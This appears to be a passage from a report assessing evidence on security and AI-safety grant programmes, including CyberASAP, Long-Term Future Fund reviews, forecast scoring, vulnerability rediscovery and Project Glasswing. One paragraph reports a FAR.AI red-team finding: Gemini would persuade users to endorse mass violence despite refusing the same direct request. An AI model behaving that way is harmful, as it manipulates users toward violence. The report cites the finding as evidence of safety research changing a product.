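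For claim C, RSM added figures from outside the programme. It estimated that 59% of CyberASAP companies had attracted significant investment, compared with 10% to 15% of early-stage university companies in general. It gave this evidence a factor of 3.9, apparently by dividing 59 by 15, and reached 98% confidence. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but selection could explain much of it, because the panels were looking for promising products and about half of the teams typically dropped out before the final stage. RSM had refused to use outside comparisons for claims A and B because of selection bias, and it should have been as cautious here.

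Claim D came out at 78%. For this claim, RSM used programme records in which 83% to 90% of 29 companies had survived, compared with a benchmark of 60% to 70% over three years. In RSM's own survey, however, 35% of participants' businesses had stopped trading, which would put survival at 65%, in the middle of the benchmark range.

Even if all four percentages were right, they would only be the chances that CyberASAP contributed something, however little. A programme that saved each team two weeks of work would get percentages as high as one that made the companies possible.

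### From £3.92 to £2.74

To estimate value for money, RSM needed the size of the effect. Adjusted for inflation, CyberASAP had cost £11.20 million, and its companies had raised £43.91 million. Dividing the second figure by the first gives £3.92 of investment per £1 spent. RSM then assumed that 70% of the investment was due to the programme and that the other 30% would have come anyway:

£3.92 × 0.70 = £2.74.

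The summary of DSIT's evaluation attributes the 70% to survey evidence, but RSM chose the figure after considering both the survey and industry benchmarks. The nine people in the survey who reported private investment credited CyberASAP with 90% of it on average. RSM called 70% conservative, which is true relative to that average, but it is fairly generous compared with the government guide that RSM cites, in which 26% to 46% of the results of business support would have happened anyway. The participants' average would have given £3.53 per £1, while the guide's shares imply between £2.12 and £2.90.

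The average of 90% also gives each respondent the same weight, although a few companies raised most of the money. KETS Quantum accounts for over £10 million, at least a quarter of the total before inflation, and the programme's records attribute only 60% to 70% of that sum to CyberASAP. An average weighted by money might have been lower.

RSM made more deductions for jobs than for investment. It started with 127 employees and counted 70% of them, or 89. It then removed 42% for jobs that replaced others in the economy and 10% for benefits that left the country, which reduced the number to 47. Multiplying by 1.625 to include work created at suppliers and elsewhere gave 76 additional jobs. Investors, like the governments in GiveWell's examples, also have other uses for their money, so some of the investment would probably have gone to other British companies anyway, though nobody knows how much.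 If that share were 42%, the £2.74 would fall to £1.59.

The evaluation also values the jobs at £8.89 million a year, or £6.35 for every £1 of annual cost. But this ratio divides one year's output from all the companies formed over the programme's life by the programme's average annual cost. Divided by the full cost of £11.20 million, that output is £0.79 per £1, though it may continue for many years. RSM also assumed that each worker produces £116,200 a year, the average for the whole cyber security sector. Large firms employ most people in the sector, while most CyberASAP companies have fewer than five employees. RSM used £73,118 per worker in its evaluation of Digital Security by Design, and using that figure here would reduce the £8.89 million to about £5.6 million.

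### Who answered the survey

The survey behind these estimates had 56 respondents, 23 from the first five years and 33 from the next three. The programme counted 113 teams in the first five years, so even if each of the 23 early respondents came from a different team, only about a fifth of those teams answered. These teams matter most because they have had time to raise money and sell products.

RSM acknowledges the low response rate but notes that earlier surveys had higher rates. It argues that where the old and new answers agree, the low response probably did not distort the results much. This argument is reasonable for questions such as whether participants liked the training. It is less reassuring for estimates of additionality, because if participants tend to give the programme too much credit, both surveys would be wrong in the same direction.

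About 60% of respondents said they had already secured further funding at least partly because of CyberASAP. Participants may overstate its effect because they feel grateful or, like other grantees, hope for more public money. The investors, mentors and university staff whom RSM interviewed often had a role in the programme too, and DSIT both funds CyberASAP and commissioned the evaluation.

The respondents didn't credit the programme with everything. Of the four companies from the early years that reported higher turnover, only one said CyberASAP was directly responsible. Of the eight respondents from the later years who had registered a business, only half said it was still operating because they had taken part. These answers suggest that respondents at least considered whether the programme had caused their results.

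As with the Sovereign Tech Fund, unsuccessful applicants would have been a better comparison group. CyberASAP received 305 applications and ran over 170 projects, so up to about 130 applications went no further. Public company records would show how many of those applicants started a business anyway, without a survey.

### Jobs and investment in place of security

Both evaluations mostly measured economic activity, partly because the programmes had economic goals. The money for Digital Security by Design came from an industrial strategy fund that aimed to raise business spending on research, and DSIT expects CyberASAP to support economic growth, so it was reasonable for RSM to count jobs and companies. But the government also justified both programmes by the need for better security, and a rise in investment shows only that investors expect customers to want a product.

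Whether a company survives can be a misleading sign of whether people use its product. CityDefend, a CyberASAP company, has closed, but another firm still sells its technology under licence. The closest evidence of adoption in DSIT's evaluation is that 15 of the 23 early participants had trialled a new product or service. RSM does not report how many customers kept using those products a year later or whether they had fewer security problems.

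The clearest security result in either evaluation was a by-product of an academic project in Digital Security by Design, which found a vulnerability in equipment from the server maker Supermicro. The company issued a patch. UKRI lists this as evidence that projects were presenting security concepts "in a unified manner". To find out how far the patch protected servers in use, an evaluator would have asked how many servers had the flaw and how many of their owners had installed the patch.

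For CHERI, the evaluation's early date reasonably explains the lack of data on attacks. New processors take years to reach the market, and RSM could not measure the effect of chips that were not yet on sale. It could still have asked independent testers to attack both Morello boards and ordinary ones and report how many attacks succeeded on each. The figures it quotes on how many flaws CHERI stops come from UKRI's own summary of the programme's results.

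The excuse is much weaker for CyberASAP, which had been running for eight years. Google had already bought one company from the first group of teams, and others were selling products. RSM asked participants about their turnover, so it could also have asked how many organisations used their products.

Waiting longer will not fill the gap unless somebody collects the data. An earlier evaluation of CyberASAP recommended regular reports on outputs such as new technologies and working demonstrations, but RSM found no sign that the programme had acted on this. CyberASAP still sets targets only for how many teams progress and how many articles it publishes about itself. A natural time to evaluate CHERI again would be 2027, the deadline for the £800 million investment target. By then, evaluators might be able to compare devices with CHERI chips to similar devices without them, if manufacturers have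 kept records of the flaws in both.

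## What have funders of d/acc and AI safety reported about their own grants?

RSM could survey CyberASAP's participants and read the programme's records. Donors usually have less evidence about what private grants for AI safety and d/acc achieved. Funders readily publish the names of their grantees, but systematic accounts of what happened after the grants are much harder to find. Some of the most useful come from outsiders who had only a few days to investigate.

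### Lists and rankings

A list of grants is the easiest thing for funders to publish because they already have one. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), for example, names 163 non-profits that would share $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism. Those grants have little to do with defensive tools, which come under the foundation's separate AI resilience programme. An evaluator can use such a list to see whom to ask about results, but funders publish it before there are any.

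The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors, also lists recipients and amounts. It chooses recipients through the S-Process, which has distributed over $100 million across several programmes, according to *Closing the LTFF*. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their total giving.

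These rankings record what people believed before the money was spent, so they aren't evidence of results. They could become useful evidence if somebody checked after three years whether the projects an evaluator ranked highly had done better than the rest. Somebody could also compare projects just above and below the funding line, as Howell did.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, often to individuals and new projects, to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million between 2017 and August 2026, when its managers announced that it was closing. The average grant was about $43,000.

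In 2021, Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* reviewed grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, about two years after they were made. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest and scored the other 23. For each one, he briefly searched Google and two online forums that many of the grantees used, then compared what he found with the grant's goals. He mostly didn't contact the grantees, partly to save money and partly to see how much an outsider could learn without their help.

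| Result | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, which seems a little low because 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. The larger problem is that six grants had very little information, so the success rate could be anywhere from 48%, if all six failed, to 74%, if all six succeeded. Those six were also bigger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the others.

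Counting those six as failures would be a mistake. Sempere was inclined to at first, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also noticed that people who had already done similar work did significantly better than those trying something new. A fund could use that finding when choosing applicants, but following it too strictly would require people to work unpaid before anyone would fund them.

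Most of these grants were not for defensive tools. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* lists grants for a one-day biosecurity summit, a research assistant for a project that used role-play to study AI strategy, and postdoctoral research in psychology, among others. The review therefore provides almost no evidence about how often a grant for a security scanner or an air filter leads to a tool in use. It is more useful as a test of how much a review with few resources can find out.

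The two grants that Sempere describes in detail also show the limits of such a review. In one, Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at roughly 7 cents per view, or perhaps 30 cents after crediting other supporters, and rated the grant more successful than expected. But he acknowledged that its value depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, or change society in some other way, and he had no measure of that.

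The other grant gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow. The centre's organiser said the money had kept it open until 2020, after which it supported itself. This implies that the centre would have closed without the grant, but the claim comes from the person who received the money.

### Why the fuller version stayed private

Sempere also wrote a longer version that goes through the grants one by one. He showed it to some of the fund's managers, and a few found it at least somewhat useful. He decided not to publish it because some grantees might find a public verdict unfair or stressful, and researchers who had produced nothing might feel worse or be treated badly by others. He thought most of these researchers had taken a reasonable risk that failed. His judgements were also speculative, and a wrong one could do the grantee a lot of harm.

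These are good reasons to leave out names, especially when a grantee is one person and the evidence comes from an internet search. They apply less to a company with a $12 million contract, whose customers may need to know that its product doesn't work. Keeping the details private also means that nobody outside the fund can check what Sempere counted as a success.

A later review, *Review of Past Grants* (2024), looked into $100,000 that the fund had awarded in July 2022 to a small company, Lone Pine Games, for a video game about how hard it is to build an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years after the award, there was no sign of the game online. The post mentions many other grants with little visible output but examines only this one in any depth, so readers can't tell from it how common such failures are.

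The fund manager who had assessed the application replied that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but that most early-stage projects end this way. Another manager believed the company had put in the promised hours. The fund had paid the whole sum without making any of it conditional on results. This manager would now try to set such conditions, but said that agreeing on them could easily double the time needed to assess an application.

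The discussion also showed that the fund had published little about results. Grantees sent progress reports every six months, so the fund's managers had more information than outsiders. One manager agreed that the fund should publish more reviews of past grants, and said it had commissioned some work of this kind but was unhappy with it. The 23 grants Sempere reviewed are less than 3% of all those the fund made.

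Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised quarterly reports with totals by subject and grant size, and some assessment of impact. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for the first report. The new fund will mostly make grants below $150,000, so it will have the same difficulty reviewing many small projects.

### What Giving What We Can checked

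Giving What We Can, which advises donors, evaluates other organisations' grantmaking to decide which funds to recommend. In 2023 it evaluated two funds that work on catastrophic risks, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, and recommended both. It spent an average of about ten researcher-days per organisation, much of that on planning and discussion, according to its report *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*.

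Both evaluations were mainly about the quality of the grantmaking. Giving What We Can was satisfied that the Long-Term Future Fund attracted good applicants, had a good basic process for choosing among them and could use more money. It criticised the fund for recording too little of its reasoning and replying slowly. None of these findings depends on whether past grants worked.

Townsend (2023) went slightly further in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*. He read some of Longview's internal documents and saw part or all of the reasoning behind six of its past grants or grant investigations. He looked at whether Longview had consulted experts, considered the case against each grant and asked who else might fund it. For one grant, made several years earlier and not from this fund, he compared Longview's forecasts with public information and found that the grantee had done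 at least as well as Longview predicted. Longview chose which grants to share, so this one success is weak evidence about the rest.

Townsend also acknowledges that Giving What We Can started the fund in 2022 and wrote its public grant reports, which left out possible downsides that Longview discussed internally. Many of the fund's grants went to projects that another funder would otherwise have supported, so a donation to the fund partly frees up money for Longview's other grants. He therefore assessed Longview's grantmaking as a whole. He saw indirect signs that Longview coordinated well with other funders, but did not check any example in detail.

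It helps to know whether a funder has a good process, particularly when results will take ten years to appear. But an evaluator can follow every step of the argument for a grant and still not learn that its main premise is wrong. Townsend, for example, says he had to rely on Longview and its advisers for most of the key premises of a technical grant.

Neither fund had a second evaluation. Giving What We Can's 2025 round covered only organisations working on global health and wellbeing, and both catastrophic-risk funds were closing by August 2026. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for an evaluation. Giving What We Can also decided that its verdict on the Long-Term Future Fund did not apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which has new staff.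 If a fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of a few people, as *Closing the LTFF* argues, a review of the results of grants from five years ago also loses much of its value when those people leave.

### From outputs to adoption

Funders sometimes report that others acted on a grantee's work. Founders Pledge's explanation of a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, describes an earlier FAR.AI test. In that test, Google's Gemini model would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused the same request made directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and reduced Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

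This is much better evidence than a published paper because it describes a change in a product people use. It doesn't show how much FAR.AI contributed to the change, since Google might have found the problem itself a few months later. Founders Pledge also cites the result as a reason to fund FAR.AI's next project, and funders naturally choose their best examples for that purpose.

The published evidence becomes thinner at each step from a grant to its effect:

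| Kind of information | What is public | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Grant lists | Recipients and amounts from the OpenAI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund | Whether the recipients delivered anything |
| Outputs | Sempere's categories for 23 grants | What the grantees produced, in all but two cases |
| Adoption | Single cases, such as Google's response to FAR.AI | How typical those cases are |
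| Counterfactual estimates | Townsend's description of how Longview considers other funders | How much difference the grants made |

### When a few grants produce most of the value

Many funders of AI safety defend their record by pointing to hits-based giving, which means making risky grants in the hope that a few great successes will make up for the failures. The Transformative AI Fund tells donors to expect most of its grants to achieve little or nothing. On this view, a count of failures is almost meaningless, and a high success rate might even mean the fund was too cautious.

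Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $40,000, or $4 million in total. Two grants produce benefits worth $5 million each, and the other 98 produce $10,000 each on average. The total benefit is $10.98 million, or about $2.75 for every $1 spent, even though 98 grants lost money. An evaluator who studied 20 of the 100 at random would miss both successes 64% of the time, and would conclude that the fund had wasted most of its money.

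This is a fair objection to small random samples, but it makes evaluation more important because the case for the fund depends on two grants. The fund's benefit falls to about $1.50 per $1 if someone else would have funded one of them, and to 25 cents if others would have funded both. An evaluator should therefore look quickly at every grant to find the likely successes, then spend most of the time working out what would have happened to those few without the money.

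Sempere's categories don't show whether the fund had any great successes, because they compare each grant with what the fund expected of it. A modest project that went slightly better than planned and one that changed a whole field would both count as "more successful than expected". Nearly all the benefit could have come from a single grant, and the categories wouldn't reveal it.

Hits-based giving can also be used to excuse any result, because a fund with no successes can always say it is still waiting for one. In the discussion of the video game, one commenter suggested that funders label their hits-based grants in advance, so they can't apply the label only to the ones that fail. A fund could also state how many large successes it expects from its next 100 grants, and what would count as one.

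### Cheap reports and random audits

Cost is the most common argument against reviewing small grants. Another commenter on *Review of Past Grants* guessed that a fund could reasonably spend 2 to 8% of its budget on reviews, but doubted that donors would like paying for them. For an average Long-Term Future Fund grant of $43,000, 2% is $860, which might buy a day of a professional's time. In a day, a reviewer could read a report and make a few calls, but not measure how many people use a tool.

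A fund could get much more for its money by asking all grantees to report on themselves and checking only some of the reports. Under a proposal in the same discussion, the fund would automatically send grantees a form showing what they had promised in their application and asking how much of it they had done. Somebody would then audit a random selection of the answers, to give everyone a reason to be honest. One reader doubted that the incentives would be strong enough and preferred outside reviews, even very superficial ones that only recorded whether a project had happened.

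Audits also let the fund correct for exaggeration. Suppose that 600 of 820 grantees report that they met their aims. An auditor checks 60 of those 600 at random and finds that 45 of the claims, or 75%, are true. The best estimate is that about 450 of the 600 met their aims, with a likely range of roughly 390 to 510. If each audit took one day and cost $1,000, the checks would cost $60,000, less than 0.2% of what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away.

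The fund could publish these totals without naming anyone, as Sempere did, which would address most of the concern about harm to grantees. For a defensive tool, the fund should also use the form to ask who uses it, how the team knows, and whether those users still had it a year later. The fund could then use the answers to identify the few projects that deserve a proper study.

### Scoring the forecasts behind a grant

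Funders can also learn from their grants by making predictions and checking them later. Staff at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, often write down predictions when they recommend a grant. They might give the grantee a 70% chance of reaching its first milestone within a year. Once the date has passed, somebody records whether the prediction came true.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each prediction, the scorer takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares:

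Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who says 50% every time scores 0.25. These invented forecasts concern the grant for the hospital scanner:

| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team is fully staffed within six months | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
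| It releases the scanner within 18 months | 80% | No | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| The scanner finds at least 70 of 100 known flaws in an outside test | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| At least 100 hospitals still use it after three years | 40% | No | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |

The squares add up to 0.90, so the Brier score is 0.90 ÷ 4 = 0.225, only slightly better than saying 50% each time. Most of the error comes from the release date. If the forecaster had given the release date a 60% chance, the score would have been 0.155.

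*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports such a score for the whole organisation. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring. They had marked 743 of these as true or false, with an average Brier score of 0.217. About half of the predictions came true, so the right comparison is 0.25, the score from giving every prediction a 50% chance. Untrained volunteers in a forecasting tournament scored about 0.21 in their first year, though they were answering different questions.

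The score combines two abilities. Calibration means that events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution means telling apart the events that will happen from those that won't. When half of all events happen, the score works out as

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + 0.25.

Coefficient Giving's resolution was 0.037, out of a possible 0.25, which puts its calibration error at about 0.004. So its staff judged their own uncertainty well, but weren't very good at telling what would succeed from what would fail. Prieto suggests this is because they usually spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast. They also seemed overconfident when they gave an event more than a 90% chance, since only slightly more than half of those events happened, though there were only eight such events.

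The result may overstate the forecasters' accuracy. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could decide unclear cases in their own favor. Staff had also not yet scored 487 predictions that were due, often because they were waiting for the grant to come up for renewal. If failed grants come up for renewal less often, their predictions may be missing from the average.

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published an updated score since then. It closed its programme of grants for forecasting research in March 2026 but says its grantmakers still often make these predictions. According to Townsend, Longview made forecasts for only some grants and checked them only when it renewed a grant.

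GiveWell has been more open about its grants in global health, where results are easier to measure. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers the 198 forecasts that had resolved, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Its researchers were slightly too pessimistic about unlikely events and slightly too optimistic about likely ones. Researchers and grantees also often expected work to finish sooner than it did. GiveWell could not score some forecasts on time because it had not yet done the analysis they depended on. GiveWell publishes forecasts on its grant pages, so outsiders can see what it expected before the results came in, and it has since published reviews that compare some past grants with those expectations.

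A good Brier score is still not evidence of a good grant, because a funder who correctly predicted that every project would fail would score perfectly. Many of Coefficient Giving's forecasts were about hiring, renewals or an expert's opinion. Only 13% were about outcomes four or more years away, when a defensive tool might begin to affect how often attacks succeed.

A single forecast also leaves out the counterfactual, because it covers only the case in which the team gets the money. Grantmakers could write two forecasts, such as a 60% chance that the scanner exists in three years with the grant and a 35% chance without it. The difference of 25 percentage points is their estimate of how much the grant raises the chance of success. If they did this for every applicant, they could later check the with-grant forecasts against the teams they funded and the without-grant forecasts against the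 teams they turned down.

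## Does fixing more vulnerabilities lead to fewer successful attacks?

A grantmaker can forecast how many vulnerabilities a team will fix and check the number a year later. Checking whether anyone is safer is far harder, so many cyber programmes report flaws found and fixed, as the AI Cyber Challenge did. But fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if criminals would otherwise have used it and users install the patch in time. Even then, the criminals may use a different flaw.

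### Few flaws or very many

Suppose attackers have a 1% chance of finding any given flaw in a program within a year. If the program has 20 flaws, they have an 18% chance of finding at least one, and fixing ten of the flaws cuts that to just under 10%. If the program has 1,000 flaws, the attackers are almost certain to find one, and fixing ten makes practically no difference. So the value of a fix depends partly on whether defenders can get the number of remaining flaws low.

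Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, so researchers look at how often people find new ones in old code. Discoveries should become rarer if the supply is shrinking. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the computer security researcher Eric Rescorla found little sign of such a decline. He used a US government index of vulnerabilities to follow four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and none showed a clear fall in the rate of discovery. He then pooled 1,391 flaws in a way he knew would exaggerate depletion. Even so, he estimated that finding half of the flaws would take about 2.5 years, and he couldn't rule out that there was no depletion.

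Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, used better data on a single system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. Rescorla's index often listed only the newer affected versions of a program, which made flaws look younger than they were. Ozment and Schechter went through the source code to find when each flaw had first appeared. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws in OpenBSD, 87 of which were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Only one of seven statistical models performed acceptably. It estimated that people had found about 68% of the original flaws by the end, leaving roughly 42.

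Fixing flaws can deplete the supply in carefully maintained software, but it takes a long time. The median lifetime of an original flaw was at least 2.6 years, and newer code added another 53 flaws. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how hard people were searching, so part of the decline may be due to people searching less. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years and added the Firefox browser. They found that both became less vulnerable with age, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

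### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla's sceptical argument also depends on how often flaws are rediscovered. When a researcher reports a flaw, attackers can learn where it was from the patch and the announcement, and many users install patches late. If the researcher had kept quiet, attackers might never have found it. If there are a huge number of flaws and searchers find them in random order, two people will rarely find the same one. In that case, reporting a flaw could cause more attacks than it prevents.

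*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) cast doubt on Rescorla's near-zero rate of rediscovery. Ozment used patch announcements and vulnerability reports for Microsoft products to show that people often find the same flaw independently within a fairly short time, though he called the evidence rough.

The best-known estimate of how often others find the same software flaws comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Ablon and Bogart of the American think tank RAND. It covers zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. For a given stockpile, others had found 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years, according to CyberScoop.

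Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's dataset was small and may have been unusual. RAND also measured how often flaws became public, so it could have missed cases where a foreign spy agency found the same flaw and kept it secret. The average exploit in RAND's collection had a life expectancy of 6.9 years, but in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an executive at Exodus, a company that sells exploits, put the average closer to one year.

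### The value of one fix

Rescorla's reasoning can be written as a formula. Let p be the chance that criminals would find the flaw by themselves. C_priv is the number of attacks they would carry out while only they knew about it, and C_pub is the number that follow once the flaw is public. Then

attacks prevented by reporting the flaw = p × (C_priv + C_pub) − C_pub.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an infusion pump that hospitals will use for another five years. If the researcher reports the flaw and the maker announces a patch, criminals attack 10 hospitals that are slow to install it. If the researcher says nothing and criminals find the flaw themselves, they attack 30 hospitals before anyone notices and 10 more after the maker announces a patch.

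| Chance that criminals find the flaw | Where the figure comes from | Attacks if the researcher says nothing | Attacks if the researcher reports it | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND's rate for one year | 2.3 | 10 | −7.7 |
| 25% | The same yearly rate for five years | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 75% | Rescorla's half-life of 2.5 years, over five years | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The same fix could therefore cause about eight attacks or prevent twenty, depending on the rediscovery rate. All three rates include rediscovery by honest researchers as well as criminals, so none is quite the right one to use.

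The answer also depends on how long criminals can use a flaw in secret. Rescorla thought secret use was unlikely to add even 10% to the total number of attacks, because victims would soon notice. If criminals managed only one attack before victims noticed, instead of 30, reporting the flaw would do more good than harm only if criminals had at least a 91% chance of finding it. His assumption about secret use may be the weakest part of his argument, since he had no good data on secret attacks.

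Faster patching makes reporting more worthwhile. If hospitals installed the patch quickly enough to cut the attacks after the announcement from 10 to 5, the break-even chance would fall from 25% to about 14%. A grant that helps hospitals install patches can therefore raise the value of reporting flaws that somebody else finds.

### Why attackers use so few flaws

Criminals ignore most of the flaws they know about, contrary to what the example assumes. Writing a reliable exploit takes work, and many flaws only crash a program or affect software that few people run. A criminal with one reliable exploit for a popular product can use it on thousands of victims.

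Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number added in those months to CVE, the standard public list of vulnerabilities, down from 2.7% in late 2023. The ratio fell because published vulnerabilities grew by 45% in six months, while newly exploited ones grew by 10%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data.

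The 1.4% is only a rough estimate of a flaw's chance of being exploited, because some of the 495 were published years earlier, other flaws published in 2026 may still be exploited later, and some attacks may have gone undetected. But if the figure is about right, a team that fixes 100 typical flaws should expect that attackers would have used only one or two of them. Another team could prevent more attacks with a single fix in the right place. A third of the newly exploited flaws were in content management systems, the software for running websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins.

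Other counts differ because companies track different things. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 newly exploited flaws for 2025. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 for the same year, up from 71, but included only newly published flaws of high severity. In a later report, Rapid7 said that newly exploited flaws rose by up to 40% in the second quarter of 2026, a much steeper rise than Garrity's. Following one company's count over time is therefore a more reliable way to tell whether exploitation is rising than combining counts from different companies.

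Governments have begun to focus on the few flaws that matter most. Since April 2026, the US agency NIST, which adds details such as severity to CVE entries, has prioritized exploited flaws and critical software, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. CVE submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. A funder could apply similar priorities by asking grantees how many of their fixes were in software that attackers target.

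### How long users take to install patches

Attackers often have plenty of time to exploit known flaws before organisations fix them. Verizon's 2024 breach report found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch was available to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. About 8% remained open after a year. These were the flaws organisations had most reason to fix quickly. The delays don't seem to be shrinking. Tenable (2026), which supplied data for the 2026 edition of Verizon's report, describes a significant increase in must-patch flaws and a widening gap between disclosure and repair.

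In Garrity's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. If organisations still patch at the pace in Verizon's 2024 figures, they will have dealt with more than half of their exposure by day 80. But for 23% of the exploited flaws, attacks began on or before the day of publication, so even an immediate patch would have come too late for the first victims.

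Sometimes users can't install a fix because the developers haven't released it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", where a security fix is in a project's main code but missing from a released version. Such a fix may help attackers, who can read the public code. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues like these into working exploits, so projects need to write and release patches faster.

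### Memory-safety flaws in Android

Google's experience with its Android phone system suggests that preventing a whole class of flaw can work better than fixing flaws one by one. In 2019, memory errors of the kind CHERI chips are meant to block made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Google reported that this share had fallen to 24% by 2024. The number of these vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022.

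Google achieved this mostly by writing new code in safer languages such as Rust, and left most of the old code in place. People gradually found and fixed flaws in the old code, and the new code added far fewer. This fits the OpenBSD study, in which old flaws slowly ran out while new code added more. Waning interest in Android would not easily explain the falling share, because people would presumably have found fewer flaws of every kind.

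These figures don't measure how many phones criminals broke into. Google said in 2022 that memory errors had accounted for 78% of the Android flaws known to have been exploited in recent years, which is some reason to expect fewer attacks. But attackers may have switched to other flaws or to tricking people into installing malicious apps, and many old phones no longer receive updates. To find out whether attacks fell, an evaluator would need to compare infection rates for similar phones with more and less memory-safe code.

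### Project Glasswing

In 2026, AI made finding flaws much easier but sped up the rest of the process far less. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April to let selected organisations search important software with Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had similar models. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before.

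Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, but Anthropic also searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities itself and publishes running totals. The November figures below come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, and a message archived by Openwall (2026) contains most of the May figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
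| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by about 3,500 and the number of patches by 532, so the maintainers' backlog tripled. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

The 12% patch rate understates how quickly maintainers worked, because many of the reports were recent and some were wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside review, often at the maintainers' request. A fairer measure is the share fixed of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers had fixed only 39% of them more than five months later, well past the usual 90-day deadline. The share could be higher only if many of the early reports turned out to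 be duplicates.

Critics such as VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), say that maintainers had fixed just 217 flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 flaws are marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, but maintainers have released patches for 629, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better count of patches, but neither measures how many users installed them.

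The reports also varied in quality. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of all candidates, and "confirmed" includes bugs that maintainers decided not to fix. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Since October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be made in public because it receives so many from all sources. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

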